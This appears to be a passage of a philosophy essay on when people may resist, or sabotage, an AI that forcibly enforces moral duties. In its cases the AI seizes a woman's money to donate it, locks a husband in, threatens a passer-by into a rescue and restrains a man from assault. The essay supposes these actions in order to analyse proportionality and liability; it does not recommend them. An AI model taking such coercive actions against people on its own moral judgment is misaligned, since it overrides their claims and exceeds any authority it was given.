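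Suppose the woman ought to give £500 to a cause of her choice by the end of the year, and nobody urgently needs it. An AI with no public office is about to take the money in November because it knows she is not going to give. She can stop it only by moving the money to an account it cannot reach or by disabling its payment system. That system is also about to deliver £1 million from willing donors to people who have lost their homes in a flood, and the donations cannot reach them any other way. If feeding a household costs £50 a week, the donations would feed 20,000 households for a week.

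Moving the money damages nothing, but if she then keeps it, people in need will be £500 worse off than if she had let the AI take it. She doesn't have to count this loss as a reason against resisting. If a thief who gives everything to the poor reaches for your wallet, you may hold on to it without working out how much good he would do. Otherwise people would lose their claims to their money whenever someone else could put it to better use. She has to count a need only if it is urgent enough to override her claim, as in the insulin case. No need here is that urgent, so she may move the money.

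Disabling the system, by contrast, is unnecessary, because she can move the money instead. Even if she could not move it, disabling the system would be disproportionate. McMahan distinguishes *narrow* proportionality, which limits harm to people who are liable to some harm, from *wide* proportionality, which limits harm to people who are not. The wide limit is much stricter, because the good that the defender achieves must be considerably greater than the harm to innocent people. The flood victims have done nothing to the woman, and they would lose 2,000 times as much as the AI is trying to take from her.

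She could argue that she would not be harming them, only preventing someone from helping them, which many philosophers think is easier to justify. But even if we count their loss at only a tenth of its value, it comes to £100,000, which is 200 times what she is protecting.

Less drastic sabotage might be permissible. Suppose she could switch off the system for an hour, delaying the flood victims' money by an hour without harming them. The repair would cost the AI's owners £100. If the owners sent the AI to take her money and she had no gentler way to stop it, the damage seems proportionate. If they could not have known what it was doing, her case for sabotage is weaker, and she should probably pay for the repair.

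It also matters where the £1 million comes from. Suppose the AI is taking £500 each from 2,000 people who all ought to give. The flood victims may need food urgently enough to override all 2,000 claims, in which case she must leave the system alone. But suppose the money is for new library books. Each of the 2,000 could move their own £500 out of reach, so it seems that one of them may protect the others by stopping the system. But she would need to consider what they want. Jonathan Parry argues that a defender may not count the benefit to people who refuse her help. If 1,500 of them were happy to let the AI choose, she could count only the other 500, who would lose £250,000 in total.

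| What she does | Damage to the AI's owners | Loss to the flood victims | May she do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves her £500 | None | None | Yes |
| Switches the system off for an hour | £100 | None | Perhaps, if she cannot move the money |
| Disables the system while it holds willing donors' money | £100 or more | £1 million | No |

### The duty she still has

Once the woman has moved her £500, she has until the end of the year to give it to someone. If she spends it on a holiday, she acts wrongly, just as she would have if the AI had never existed. The AI's wrong does not excuse her, because the people she ought to help had no part in it.

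This partly answers the complaint that the argument for resistance protects people who resist so that they can do wrong. She can keep her money from the AI and then do her duty. She might have a good reason to resist, if she wants the £500 to go to the hospice that nursed her mother. The AI would then have been mistaken about what she was going to do, though not about what she ought to do. But her claim does not depend on having a good reason, and she does not wrong the AI even if she hides the money out of meanness.

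The husband in *Affair* cannot separate the two so easily. If he has a claim against being locked in, he may pick the lock, but he ought then to stay home, and it is hard to see why he would pick it if he meant to stay. His wife, unlike any particular charity, also has a claim to what he is putting at risk. So even if the AI has no complaint about his picking the lock, she has a complaint if he then leaves to pursue the affair. Her likely suffering also counts against his resisting in order to do so.

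### When resisting lets a child drown

In *Pond* the passer-by cannot resist the AI first and do his duty later, because the child may drown while he refuses to go in or runs away.

If others may enforce an easy rescue, the AI does not wrong the bystander by using a proportionate threat, and he has nothing to defend himself against. If the libertarians are right that no one may enforce it, or if this particular AI lacks the standing to threaten him, he has a complaint, but he is in the same position as the man whom the dictator's son is about to slap. He should still rescue the child and complain afterwards, because resisting would spare him only ten minutes and a wet suit, and the child would die.

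If Barry and Øverland are right that refusing an easy rescue increases what others may demand, the passer-by may also have made himself liable to more than a threat. Adil Haque, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, disagrees and limits a person's liability to what the original duty required. On either view, the passer-by could not complain about getting his clothes wet.

The AI could still go too far. If it kept hitting the passer-by after he had turned back, he could defend himself, as long as he still reached the child in time. If it tried to drive him into a current that would probably kill him, he would have no duty to go, and it would be threatening his life. He could then smash the AI to escape, even though the child would drown and her death would be just as terrible as before, because he would be saving his life rather than his suit.

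In *Assault*, the man has an even weaker case for resisting. The AI's grip only stops him from hitting his neighbour, so it wrongs him no more than a valid arrest would, and he may not struggle. If Mill or Hirsch is right, the same holds for many other people whom an AI stops from doing wrong. This argument doesn't show that they may resist, however much they dislike being stopped.

Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich (2025), whose view the encyclopedia also describes, argue that a threatener can be liable to defensive force for acting impermissibly, even if it would wrong nobody. Suppose an AI makes an ungrateful man write a thank-you letter, and the only objection is that policing gratitude harms society. If Bowen and Goodrich are right, the AI might still be liable to force that protected everyone else from that harm. The amount of force would depend on how much the AI was harming society,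 not on how much the man hated writing the letter.
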